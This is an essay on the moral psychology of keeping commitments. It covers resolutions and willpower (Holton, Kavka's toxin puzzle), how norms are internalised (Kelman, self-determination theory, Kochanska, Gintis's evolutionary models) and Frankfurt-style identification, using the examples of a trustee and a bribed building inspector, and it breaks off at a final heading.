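Richard Holton's explanation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) is based on resolutions, which he defines as intentions formed partly to withstand contrary desires that you expect to have. If you resolve tonight to get up at six, for example, you already expect that at six you will want to stay in bed. An ordinary intention to have soup for lunch, which you might drop when you see the menu, isn't formed with such desires in mind.

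Temptation often changes people's judgment as well as their desires. At six in the morning, another hour in bed may seem reasonable, so if you reconsider your resolution to get up, you will probably decide wrongly. Holton therefore thinks that willpower is largely a matter of not reconsidering. You can remind yourself why you made the resolution, as long as you don't treat the matter as undecided. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. This differs from Aristotle's incontinence, which requires acting against your own judgment, because someone who has talked himself into staying in bed no longer thinks he should get up.

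A trustee might resolve, on the day he accepts the $10,000, to give it to the heirs whatever happens. Two years later he loses his job, and he thinks that the heirs are rich and would only waste the money. If he starts to work out who needs it more, he will probably keep it. If he has strong willpower, he will remind himself that he has already decided and mail them the money.

A trustee who refuses to reconsider a resolution may become merely stubborn. Aristotle separates continent people, who resist passion but listen to reason, from obstinate people, who resist reason because they enjoy winning arguments. He also mentions Neoptolemus, a character in Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, who agrees to trick a sick man but rightly abandons the plan because he can't bear to lie. Holton similarly allows that people should reconsider when a change of circumstances defeats the purpose of the resolution,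 for example if the trustee found a letter naming a different heir. But the trustee can't always tell a reason from a temptation without thinking about it, and thinking about it may reopen the question of whether to keep the resolution. Holton therefore relies on people having good habits about when to reconsider, which they have to acquire before the temptation comes.

### The toxin puzzle

It may seem irrational to refuse to reconsider when reconsidering would change your mind. A puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows when this worry is serious. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you pass, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it whether or not you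 drink the toxin.

By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this now, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, and that we also need a reason to do what we intend. Gauthier disagreed. In line with his view of dispositions, he argued that drinking is rational because it belongs to a plan that leaves you better off than you would have been without the plan.

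Even if Kavka is right, some resolutions are rational. You have a good reason to get up at six, and sleepiness only hides it for a while, so refusing to reconsider protects you from a mistake. In the toxin case, you have no such reason to drink, so refusing to reconsider would only make you ill.

For a purely selfish trustee, passing on the secret deposit is like drinking the toxin, because any reward for seeming trustworthy came before the friend died. A selfish person who foresaw this could only have pretended to intend to pass the money on. But a trustee who cares about the heirs' claim has the same reason to send the money after the death as he had before it. His resolution helps him act on that reason when he is tempted, but it couldn't replace the reason if he had never had it.

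### As the reward rises

Suppose the secret deposit were $10 million. Someone who returns money only to avoid guilt would keep a large enough sum, and $10 million is probably large enough. A continent trustee has no such fixed threshold, but his desire for the money presumably grows with the sum, and he has to resist it every time it returns. If he had a 1% chance of giving in each day, independently of the other days, he would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year while he looked for the heirs. At 0.1% a day, his chance would be about 69%.

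A resolution reduces how often a trustee has to struggle against temptation, because he has no struggle when he doesn't reconsider the question. The resolution may fail suddenly when someone offers far more than he expected, since he can tell himself that he never resolved to refuse that much. For Kant, the trustee's duty is the same whether the sum is $10 or $10 million. But Kant claims only that the trustee can do his duty, and a larger sum gives him a stronger inclination to overcome.

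In theory, virtuous people should keep their commitments longest. If the heirs' claim stops the money from counting as a reason at all, a larger sum adds no temptation and a year's wait adds no daily risk of giving in. This risks being true by definition, because McDowell could say of anyone who gave in that desire had clouded their view and they were never fully virtuous. We can test the claim by comparing people who feel a temptation with people who don't. Berman and Small's students thought the husband who had felt tempted was more likely to cheat on his wife in future (5.5 out of 9) than the one who never had (3.2), but they were only guessing about an imaginary man. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht (2017) followed real students for a semester and found that those who experienced more temptation made less progress towards their goals, while effort to resist made no difference.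 These were ordinary personal goals, not moral commitments, and whether people have stable moral dispositions at all is a separate question.

Virtue may protect less well against a clever argument than against a large sum. A virtuous trustee listens to reasons, so someone who wants him to keep the money would do better to argue that it could feed hungry children than to offer him more. An earlier resolution to hand the money over is more useful here, because he made it before he had anything to gain from being persuaded. McDowell, quoted by Haug, thought that the best we usually meet with is virtue mixed with some continence. A trustee with that mixture has good reason to send the money promptly, before he thinks of more arguments for keeping it.

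## Internalisation: how an outside demand becomes one's own

Psychologists use the term internalisation for the process by which a demand from other people becomes a standard a person follows for its own sake. For example, a father makes his daughter give back a borrowed toy, and thirty years later she posts $10,000 to strangers without anyone making her. Aristotle would say that she had become just through practice.

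### Compliance, relationships and values

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished conforming in public from agreeing in private. He came to think this left out people such as converts to extreme movements, who sincerely change their beliefs but need the movement's constant support to keep them. So he distinguished three processes, as he recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). In compliance, people go along with somebody to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they go along to keep a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, as a recruit might adopt his unit's opinions. In internalisation, they accept a view because it fits their own values.

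Kelman tested this in 1954 on Black first-year college students, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews arguing that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended. Most of the students disagreed. One speaker controlled money that their college needed, another was an admired student leader, and a third was a history professor who knew the subject well. The fourth, used as a control, had none of these advantages. The students then answered three questionnaires. They signed one, expecting the speaker to see it. They answered another anonymously, with the speaker still fresh in their minds, and the last a week or two later in a setting unrelated to him.

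Kelman predicted that each kind of influence would last only as long as the condition that supported it, and the results matched. Students agreed with the man who controlled the money only when he would see their answers. They agreed with the student leader even when they answered anonymously, but not once they had stopped thinking about him. They agreed with the professor on all three questionnaires.

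These were opinions, and holding them for two weeks required no sacrifice. But Kelman's predictions are easy to apply to the secret deposit. A trustee who merely complies will pay as long as the lawyer has a copy of the receipt. One who wants to remain a loyal friend may pay while he still thinks about his friend every day, but less reliably ten years later. One who has internalised the heirs' claim has a reason to pay whenever he remembers whose money it is, though Kelman adds that a competing value can still outweigh an internalised one.

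Kelman had already found that pressing people to agree can increase compliance but reduce how much their beliefs change. For his doctorate, he had seventh-graders listen to a talk that contradicted their views on comic books, then write essays. The pupils he pressed to agree, with an attractive and certain reward, wrote the most favourable essays, but those he left freer to choose changed their minds more.

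### From threat to conviction

Kelman's three processes do not easily account for someone who obeys a rule when alone, but only to avoid guilt. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory places this person on a scale from obeying others to acting on one's own values.

Suppose a cashier gives a girl $20 too much in change. At six, she hands it back because her mother is watching. Deci and Ryan call this external regulation. At ten, she hands it back even when she is alone, because she would feel like a thief all evening if she didn't, but she slightly resents the rule. This is introjection, in which a person obeys a demand to avoid guilt or protect their self-esteem without endorsing it. At sixteen, she has worked on a till, knows that the cashier may have to make up the difference, and thinks it matters to give the money back. Deci and Ryan call this identified regulation. It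 is very different from Kelman's identification because she accepts the value itself, whoever taught it to her. At thirty, she bills her clients and pays her taxes honestly out of the same concern, and being honest only in shops would make no sense to her. This is integrated regulation. People need not go through these stages in order, and she might have understood the cashier's problem at six.

A sanction account explains her behaviour well at six, when she is avoiding her mother's anger, and at ten, when she is avoiding her own guilt. It explains her behaviour less well at sixteen.

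These kinds of motive also seem to differ in how long they last. Luc Pelletier and colleagues (2001) asked 369 competitive swimmers why they swam, then checked who was still swimming 10 and 22 months later. Those who valued what training did for them were more likely to have continued at both dates. Those who trained to avoid guilt were more likely to have continued at 10 months, but not at 22. Swimmers who trained because of pressure from others were more likely to have quit by 22 months. Richard Koestner and colleagues (1996) found a similar difference in politics. People who followed politics because they thought it important were more likely to vote, while those who did so out of guilt or pressure were easier to persuade. However, swimming and following politics are not much like keeping a moral commitment such as returning a deposit, and people who value an activity may differ in other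 ways from people who feel guilty about it.

Deci and colleagues (1994) avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of people by running an experiment. They gave students a dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen, and varied whether the experimenter explained why the task was useful, admitted that it was boring, and spoke of choice instead of obligation. Students who got at least two of these supports did more of the task later, when they were free to stop, and among them, those who did the most tended to say that it was important. Among students who got one or none, those who kept going longest tended to value the task less. They seem to have been pushing themselves, as one would expect if they had introjected the demand.

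Parents may produce introjection by making their affection depend on good behaviour. Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Deci (2004) found that students who remembered such parents did more of what their parents had wanted, but felt compelled to do it. They also reported brief satisfaction when they succeeded, shame when they failed and resentment towards their parents. Because the study relied on memories, resentful students may have recalled their parents as colder than they were.

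### The forbidden toy

Children who obey because of a threat should stop when the threat is gone. Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested this by telling boys in primary school not to play with an expensive toy robot. He told some only that playing with it would be wrong, and others that if they did, he would be very angry and would have to do something about it. Then he left each boy alone with the robot and some duller toys, and almost all of them obeyed.

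Several weeks later, a different adult let the boys who had obeyed play with whatever they liked and said nothing about the threat. Roughly seven in ten boys who had heard the severe threat played with the robot, compared with about three in ten who had heard the mild one.

Freedman explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. A boy who leaves the robot alone because a man will be furious knows why he did it, but a mild warning gives him less reason for his restraint, so he may conclude that he didn't want the robot much or that he is the kind of boy who does as he should. When the adult stayed in the room during the first session, the severity of the threat made little difference later. The effect therefore seems to depend on resisting temptation alone, with barely enough pressure to do it.

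Freedman's boys might have talked themselves out of wanting the robot without acquiring a moral standard. OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which children who obeyed a mild threat afterwards liked the forbidden toy less than before. But Mark Lepper found in 1973 that the effect can spread to other temptations. Three weeks after resisting a toy under a mild threat, children cheated less at an unrelated game than children who had resisted under a severe one, so liking the toy less can't be the only reason.

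### Conscience in small children

Parents can't always find a threat that is barely strong enough, and they usually say something to the child as well. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents respond when a child has hurt somebody. They may assert power by shouting, smacking or taking away privileges, or withdraw love by being cold. Or they may use what Hoffman called induction, which means explaining to the child how the victim was harmed, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying because he fell."

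Hoffman thought induction works because children already feel some distress when others are upset. The parent's explanation directs the child's attention to the victim and makes it clear who caused the tears, which turns the child's sympathy into guilt. After hundreds of such episodes, the child remembers that pushing hurts people but has forgotten who said so, and the thought feels like their own. Some pressure is still useful to get the child to listen, but too much makes the child think about the angry parent instead of the victim.

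Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) found that middle-class American seventh-graders whose mothers often used induction showed more guilt and were readier to admit what they had done. Those whose mothers relied on power did worse on these measures, and withdrawing love made little consistent difference. They found few such patterns among working-class families, so the theory may describe one way of raising children better than it describes others.

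Hoffman's data came mostly from questionnaires, whereas the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska, working in Iowa, watched the children. A mother would tell her toddler to tidy up after playing, or not to touch a shelf of attractive toys. Some children took up the task eagerly and needed no reminders, which Kochanska called committed compliance. A toddler might go up to the shelf, shake her head and say "no, no" to herself. Others obeyed only while their mother kept prompting them, which Kochanska called situational compliance. The mother then left the room. In some sessions, a stranger came in, played happily with the forbidden toys and went away.

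Children who had shown committed compliance were more likely to leave the toys alone when nobody was there, but situational compliance did not predict this. Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray (2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age and found that committed compliance was much more common with "don't touch" than with "tidy up". Kochanska and colleagues (2010) later found that children who had kept their parents' rules when alone as toddlers and preschoolers behaved better at about six and a half. How the children described themselves, such as whether they said they felt bad after breaking something, partly explained the link. This supports Krettenauer and Stichter's suggestion that wanting to be a moral person helps people become one.

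Kochanska (1997) found that the kind of parenting that seemed to help children develop a conscience depended on their temperament. Among fearful children, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience. Among fearless children, gentle discipline made little difference, but a warm and secure relationship with their mother predicted a stronger conscience. If temperament explained everything, neither kind of parenting should have mattered, though temperament might still explain some compliance, since timid children find it easier to keep their hands off a forbidden toy.

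Genes are harder to rule out. A calm mother who explains things patiently may also pass on genes that make her child calm. Children also affect how their parents treat them, since it is easier to reason with a child who listens. Kirby Deater-Deckard and Thomas O'Connor (2000) found that parents' relationships with identical twins were more alike than their relationships with fraternal twins, which suggests that children's own genes partly shape these relationships. Kochanska's observations can't rule out these explanations. Freedman avoided the problem by randomly assigning boys to the two threats, but his experiment shows only how one sentence affected their resistance to one temptation.

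Kochanska's samples were also small, at around 100 mostly white families. With 100 children, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one from about 0.1 to 0.5, and splitting the sample by temperament makes the estimates even less precise. So committed compliance probably predicts how well children behave when alone, but the different routes for fearful and fearless children are less certain.

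### How a capacity to value norms could spread

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) argues that evolution can favour children who internalise norms, even though someone who obeyed norms only when it was in their interest would seem to leave more offspring than someone who also obeyed when it wasn't. Animals act on desires that suit the environment in which they evolved, rather than aiming to have offspring. Human culture changes much faster than genes, so a person born with the old desires may not want what now helps them, such as steady work or clean habits. The capacity to acquire new desires from parents and neighbours is therefore an advantage. People without it could imitate those who have it, but they lack the desire to do so.

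In Gintis's model, a gene allows people to internalise norms, at a biological cost u. A useful norm raises fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring, by a proportion t. An internaliser who holds this norm has fitness

(1 + t)(1 − u),

compared with 1 for somebody who can't internalise. With the values Gintis used in a simulation, t = 0.3 and u = 0.05, this comes to about 1.24. Suppose the same person also absorbs an altruistic norm that lowers their fitness by 5%. They still have about 1.17, so they do better than the non-internaliser, and the altruistic norm has "hitchhiked" on the useful one.

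People who hold both norms would do better still with only the useful one, but nothing marks which norm is useful, and people learn them together. Gintis also assumes that schools, rituals and gossip teach the altruistic norm to some of the children who didn't learn it from their parents. If everybody already holds the norm, it survives as long as the share of those children who learn it this way is greater than the proportion by which it lowers fitness. But people sometimes copy whoever is doing best, which favours dropping the norm. If 30% of those children learn it this way and it lowers fitness by 5%, it survives until the rate of such copying exceeds about 36%.

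It is harder to explain how the capacity got started. When internalisers are rare, they nearly always have children with non-internalisers, and each child has only a one in four chance of getting both the gene and the norm. Two parents need two children to replace themselves, so without a fitness advantage the combination would halve in each generation. It spreads only if (1 + t)(1 − u) is greater than 2, which means a useful norm would have to more than double a person's fitness. Gintis can avoid this requirement by assuming that internalisers tend to pair up with each other, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

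Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, treated internalisation as a matter of degree. In a simplified version of their model, a person values an act at

(1 − η) × material gain + η × the worth that the norm gives it,

where η runs from 0, for someone immune to norms, to 1, for someone who will make any sacrifice. If the norm makes returning the $10,000 worth $15,000, you return it when η is above 0.4. Anyone with η below 1 would keep a large enough sum, so in this model the norm outweighs the money and never silences it in McDowell's sense. Most simulated people ended up somewhere in the middle, with a few at each extreme.

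Internalisation evolved much more easily when groups taught their members to punish free riders than when they taught them only to contribute. One reason, according to Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, is that people who contribute willingly spare their group from having to punish them. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* found that preaching cooperation too strongly could backfire. When the norm put the highest value on contributing and only half as much on punishing, the capacity to internalise barely evolved and almost nobody cooperated, presumably because free riders could exploit those who internalised the norm.

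Internalisation would be less necessary if every violation were punished, so Odouard and colleagues simulated a society in which about half of all acts went unseen and selfish people knew how likely they were to be caught. Internalisers in the simulation copied whatever most of the group did, even when doing so left them worse off. They never made up more than about a third of the population, and cooperation rose most when they averaged about a tenth. Most of the increase came from other people cooperating more, because internalisers helped start periods of high cooperation and made them last longer. If real societies are similar, a few people who have internalised a norm could make a large difference to how the rest behave.

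The same mechanism can spread bad norms. When most of a group cheats, Odouard and colleagues' internalisers learn to cheat. Gintis accepts that once people can internalise norms, nothing in their genes stops them from adopting norms that hurt everyone, such as dangerous contests of physical prowess. He relies on competition between groups to remove such norms. In his simulation of 256 groups, harmful norms died out and the share of people with the altruistic norm rose from 10% to more than 85%. But competition between groups removes only norms that weaken the group. A norm of robbing or enslaving outsiders might help a group grow, and its members could follow it as faithfully as other people keep promises.

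### Whether norm psychology is learned

Gintis assumes a gene for internalisation, and many researchers believe that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that we learn to be normative much as we learn to read. Reading is important even though we didn't evolve a mental organ for it, so the importance of norms doesn't by itself show that we evolved mechanisms for them.

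On Heyes's account, small children rely on kinds of learning that rats and birds share. She imagines a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child does it for smiles and attention. But the sensation of standing up comes just before the smiles so often that it becomes pleasant itself, and the child then stands for its own sake. Older children learn from conversation to think about what others expect of them, and to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt or shame. Heyes describes these emotions as self-punishments that make good behaviour depend less on others enforcing it.

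Approval suits this kind of learning. As *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* notes, a scolding does less harm than a poisonous mushroom, and it comes at once, whereas a crop fails months after the farmer's mistake. (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes uses a related idea, approval reward, to explain human motives.)

In some experiments, children under four see an adult move an object in a certain way, then protest when a puppet does it differently. Some researchers take the children's cries of "No!" as a sign of an early concern with rules. Heyes thinks the children may just dislike the unfamiliar and have learned that "No!" makes people stop. To test this, she proposes first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If ordinary learning explains their protests, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult.

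Heyes's theory explains well how an act first done for rewards could come to be done without them, but less well why it would continue. Animals usually lose interest in a signal once it stops leading to food, so the Victorian child's pleasure in standing should also fade if nobody ever smiles again. Heyes can reply that habit and explicit beliefs take over, but then the beliefs may be what keeps someone to a commitment for decades without thanks.

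### A valued end or a sanction moved indoors

Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, quotes two definitions of an internalised norm. Gintis defines it as one that people enforce partly through their own shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem, so those who follow it may still be avoiding a sanction, but one they now impose on themselves. Gavrilets and Richerson say that following the norm has become an end in itself, which means the person has acquired a new goal. Gintis uses both ideas, since he also writes that people value such behaviour for its own sake.

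The mathematics fits either definition. One formula in *Modelling social norms* subtracts

½A(x − y)²

from a person's utility, where x is what they do, y is what they think they should do, and A is how much the gap bothers them. We can read this as the pain of falling short or as the lost value of doing right.

Kelly imagines a driver who loves speed but stays below 55 miles an hour to avoid a ticket. On a stretch of road she knows has no police, she speeds up. Kelly calls the limit an incentivised norm for her, because she follows it only to avoid the penalty. A driver who had internalised the limit would stay below 55 even there. Kelly thinks internalised norms act on us directly, without our reasoning about them, so breaking one takes effort. He contrasts them with avowed norms, which people deliberately adopt, such as writing in a journal for half an hour every day.

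This suggests a third possibility, that a driver who keeps to 55 automatically neither fears guilt nor cares about road safety. Kelly leaves open whether her motivation comes from emotions such as anger and disgust, from a wider mixture of desires and the urge to imitate, or from bare good and bad feelings. It might also come from a basic human motive to follow norms that doesn't reduce to any of these. He suggests looking for signs of such a motive in other animals and ruling out the alternatives one by one.

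Raising the reward for breaking a norm isn't enough to show whether people keep it because they value it or because they want to avoid guilt. *The Rationale for Consuming Cognitive Enhancement Drugs in University Students and Teachers* found that people who had strongly internalised a norm against such drugs were about equally unwilling to take them however useful they were, while others became much more willing as the benefits grew. The first group could have been unmoved by the benefits because they valued the norm, or because they expected to feel so guilty that no benefit on offer would make up for it. Participants were also only saying what they would do.

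The guilt pill is a better test, because it removes the guilt without changing the act. In the laboratory, ignorance can also spare people guilt. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When people could see that taking the $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took the $5. Other participants didn't know which choice was better for the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half of them didn't click. Someone who cared how the stranger fared would want to know. But not knowing would be better for someone who only wanted to avoid guilt, and a trustee with that motive would avoid finding out whether the friend had any heirs.

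Another test is to remove the reason for the norm and see whether the motive goes too. If the heirs learn everything and freely tell the trustee to keep the money, a trustee who cared about their claim can keep it without guilt. A trustee who had introjected a rule against keeping other people's money might still feel like a thief. Similarly, many people who leave a strict religion no longer believe that eating a forbidden food is wrong, but they still feel guilty when they eat it and would gladly be rid of the guilt.

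## Identification: acts a person cannot bring themselves to do

People who have left a strict religion but still feel guilty about eating a forbidden food have a feeling they would rather not have. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) thought that attitudes like this, towards our own desires and feelings, are what make us persons. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he observes that many animals want things, but only humans seem to want to have some desires and be rid of others. Identification, in his sense, means endorsing a motive as one's own. (Kelman's use of the word is different.)

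### Desires about desires

Suppose a developer offers a building inspector $50,000 in cash to approve a block of flats with a faulty fire escape. Nobody will ever trace the money or blame her for the fault. She wants to take the money, and she also wants to refuse it. Frankfurt calls these first-order desires, because they are desires to do something. She also wants her desire to refuse to be the one that moves her, which he calls a second-order volition. Wanting only to have a desire is not a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it.

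Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, so he takes the drug against his will. Another is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third never considers which of his desires he wants to act on, and Frankfurt calls him a wanton. Under the simplest sanction account, everyone is a wanton, and the inspector acts on whichever is stronger, her greed or her fear of guilt. On Frankfurt's account, she also wants one of those motives, rather than the other, to determine what she does.

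People can endorse a motive without thinking it good, since they sometimes accept their motives reluctantly. But a motive they disown gives them no reason to act. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, imagines a father who has a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. Because he has disowned the urge, it gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. If the inspector disowns her wish for the bribe, the $50,000 likewise gives her no reason to take it, and neither would $100,000. This resembles McDowell's view that a moral requirement can silence a temptation, but McDowell would say that the inspector sees the situation correctly, while Frankfurt would say that she refuses to let a desire count as a reason.

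### The regress objection

A second-order volition is still a desire, and the inspector could have doubts about it too. If she needs a third-order desire to endorse it, she will need a fourth to endorse the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson objected that this stops the series arbitrarily. He argued that people can also be wantons about their second-order desires, and that adding such a desire to a conflict only adds another competing desire.

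Frankfurt later compared the decision to checking a sum. You could check it forever, but it is reasonable to stop once you are confident that you would keep getting the same answer. He also came to describe a wholehearted person as someone satisfied with a motive, meaning that they have no wish to change it. The inspector can be wholehearted and still feel greedy, as long as she has completely disowned the greed.

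This stops the regress, because being satisfied with a desire is not another desire that needs endorsing. But a person might be satisfied because they are complacent, or because somebody has manipulated them. Frankfurt accepts this. He thinks a willing addict can be fully responsible for taking a drug even if someone else deliberately made him an addict. Frankfurt is concerned with whether people accept their motives now, so his theory explains little about how they acquire them.

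Watson's alternative relies on a person's values, which he defines roughly as the principles and aims they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby desires something she does not value at all. Watson adds that when people decide what to do, they usually ask which action is most worthwhile, not which of their desires they want to act on. On this view, the inspector is thinking about the fire escape. A bigger bribe might make her want the money more, but it wouldn't make approving the flats any more worthwhile. The regress stops because she can reject some of her values only by relying on others.

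Watson also separates values from guilt. A man brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about ending a marriage that he sees no reason to continue. Deci and Ryan would say that he has introjected the rule. Watson treats the man's aversion to divorce as a desire that may conflict with his values, as hunger or lust can. But Watson later admitted that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't think best. For example, you can stay up all night to finish a bad novel without feeling that some outside force is moving you.

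In *Responsibility for Self*, Charles Taylor (1976) explains why being offered a bribe differs from an ordinary conflict between two desires. Someone who wants both lunch and a swim can swim first and eat later, but changing the order would not let the inspector both take the bribe and be honest, because refusing such offers is part of being honest.

### "I can do no other"

Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from wanting it. You might want to flick a crumb off the table, but you wouldn't mind if the desire disappeared. If you care about something, you want to go on wanting it, and you try to revive your interest if it fades. People who care enough about something find some acts unthinkable and cannot will them, because those acts would betray what they care about. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity.

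His example, in *The importance of what we care about* (1982), is Martin Luther, the German friar who refused to take back his criticisms of the Church before the emperor in 1521. Luther supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other," although historians doubt he used those words. He was physically able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it. An unwilling addict may also say that he can't do otherwise, but he would gladly take a pill to remove his craving, whereas Luther would presumably have refused a pill that made him able to recant. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* notes that people who quote Luther do not see this kind of incapacity as a deficit.

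Luther is an imperfect example because he may also have had punishment in mind. He believed in hell, and according to accounts of the speech, he also said that acting against conscience was neither right nor safe.

Frankfurt thinks that some choices should not need deliberation. If a man carefully weighed whether to destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger, something would be wrong with him even if he decided against it. An inspector who finds the bribe unthinkable does not calculate whether $50,000 is enough. Frankfurt also thinks that our choices would be arbitrary without such limits. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this. Frankfurt admits that people are often wrong about what they could bring themselves to do, so the inspector may be mistaken when she says that she could never take a bribe.

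### Integrity and practical identity

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job puts a strain on her and their small children. A colleague offers to get him a well-paid job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague adds that if George refuses, the job will go to a more eager chemist who will develop the weapons faster. So a utilitarian would tell George to accept.

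Williams thinks this treats George's opposition to the weapons as one preference among many, when it is a commitment he has built his life on. Requiring him to drop it whenever the calculation went against him would, Williams says, be an attack on his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

The salary tempts George as a bribe would, but the colleague's argument might be a good reason to take the job. A critic could say that George is protecting his moral purity and that future victims will suffer for it. Williams later replied that people with integrity act on their convictions and need not think about their integrity at all. This reply clears George of vanity but doesn't show that he is right to refuse.

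In *Moral Incapacity* (1993), Williams examines what people mean when they say "I can't" about an act they refuse on moral grounds. Someone who can't lift a 200-kilogram weight can't lift it by accident either, but George, who is offered a job working on weapons, could be tricked into doing that work. He just can't do it knowingly. His incapacity also differs from the disgust that would stop him from eating a rat, because he discovers it by thinking about his reasons. When he concludes that he can't take the job, he is both making a decision and learning something about himself.

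A person facing a robber might also say "I have to". Williams (1986), in *How Free Does the Will Need to Be?*, suggests that this conclusion expresses only what the victim needs to protect, whereas in other situations it usually expresses something the person deeply identifies with. If the inspector's conclusion that she can't approve the flats expresses such an identification, she has discovered that she won't trade her honesty for gain, rather than decided how much it is worth.

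Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, starts from our ability to step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that we answer by relying on a practical identity, a description under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living, such as being a parent or a friend. If the inspector values herself as someone the tenants can rely on, she can't take the bribe without ceasing to be that person. She would lose that identity in the act itself, not as a later punishment. Korsgaard says that losing a deep enough identity is as bad as dying, or worse.

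Korsgaard admits that people can commit small betrayals and remain more or less who they were. The inspector may know that she would no longer be honest if she always took bribes, but that she could take one and go back to her old ways. Hume's sensible knave reasons like this. It also seems odd for her to refuse a bribe because of her identity when tenants might die in a fire. Korsgaard could reply that the inspector's identity explains why the tenants' safety matters to her, and that she need only think about the tenants.

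### "I could not live with myself"

Some people who refuse to do wrong say that they could not live with themselves if they did it. In 1964, the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote about people who had refused to take part in Nazi crimes. She thought they were unwilling to live with themselves as murderers. A sanction theorist would take such statements as predictions of unbearable guilt. For some people they probably are, and even those with other reasons presumably expect to feel guilty.

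Suppose the inspector has a week to live and could leave the $50,000 to her sister. If she had been refusing the bribe to avoid years of guilt, she should now be much more willing to take it, because she would feel guilty for only a week. If she still refuses just as firmly, the reason is probably that she is unwilling to be someone who took a bribe, even briefly.

Another test is a stronger version of the guilt pill, which would also make the inspector stop caring about the tenants, so that she would take the money gladly. A person who only wanted to avoid feeling bad should prefer this pill to the original. On Frankfurt's account, the inspector would refuse it, because caring about the tenants includes wanting to go on caring about them. A sanction theorist could reply that she refuses because the thought of taking the pill disgusts her, but this disgust, like guilt, seems to depend on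 her already caring about them.

### Measuring moral identity

Psychologists have tried to measure how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. As Krettenauer and Stichter recount, Augusto Blasi found in a 1980 review that people's moral judgments alone did not predict their actions well. He suggested that people act on a judgment when they also feel personally responsible for acting and want to be consistent with who they are. This wish for consistency is strongest in people who see being moral as central to themselves.

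Karl Aquino and Americus Reed (2002) developed the best-known scale of moral identity. People read a list of nine traits, such as being caring, fair and honest, and rate ten statements about them. Half the statements measure internalisation, for example whether having these traits is an important part of who you are. The rest measure symbolisation, or how much you display the traits through things like your clothes and hobbies. In one of their studies, internalisation predicted whether high-school students gave food to the needy, but symbolisation did not. The scale can't fully separate identification from internal sanctions, because one internalisation statement is about whether having the traits would make you feel good.

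Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. If you split people in half on each measure, about 57% of those with stronger moral identities would be in the better-behaved half, compared with 43% of the others. Krettenauer and Stichter call this link average for social psychology, and slightly stronger than the one between moral emotions and behaviour.

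Studies based entirely on self-reports found a stronger link between moral identity and behaviour, perhaps because people who want to look good exaggerate both their values and their good deeds. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who help others may come to see themselves as helpful. Experimenters can test this by reminding only some participants of their moral identity and comparing how the two groups behave, but studies that did so, or that measured identity indirectly, found the weakest links. Moral identity therefore probably affects behaviour, but less than it appears to in questionnaires.

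Krettenauer and Stichter suggest that some kinds of moral identity make it easier to behave badly. People who mainly want to appear moral may become hypocrites, like those in Batson's experiments who flipped a coin and then ignored the result. Others may use their past good deeds to excuse a bad one.

A weak average link could also hide a few people for whom morality is central. For *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans whom experts had nominated for their long moral commitment. One of them, Suzie Valadez, fed poor families who lived around a rubbish dump in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Not all of the 23 scored highly on a standard test of moral reasoning. But most were cheerful, felt certain about what they should do and saw little conflict between their own interests and their moral goals. Many denied that they had been brave, much as some people who rescued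 Jews from the Nazis said they had no choice.

This sounds like Frankfurt's wholeheartedness. However, Colby and Damon's study had no comparison group, and people looking back over decades may forget their doubts. Colby and Damon also chose people whose ideals included respect for humanity in general, so they could not find out whether wholehearted people tend to be good.

### The wholehearted fanatic

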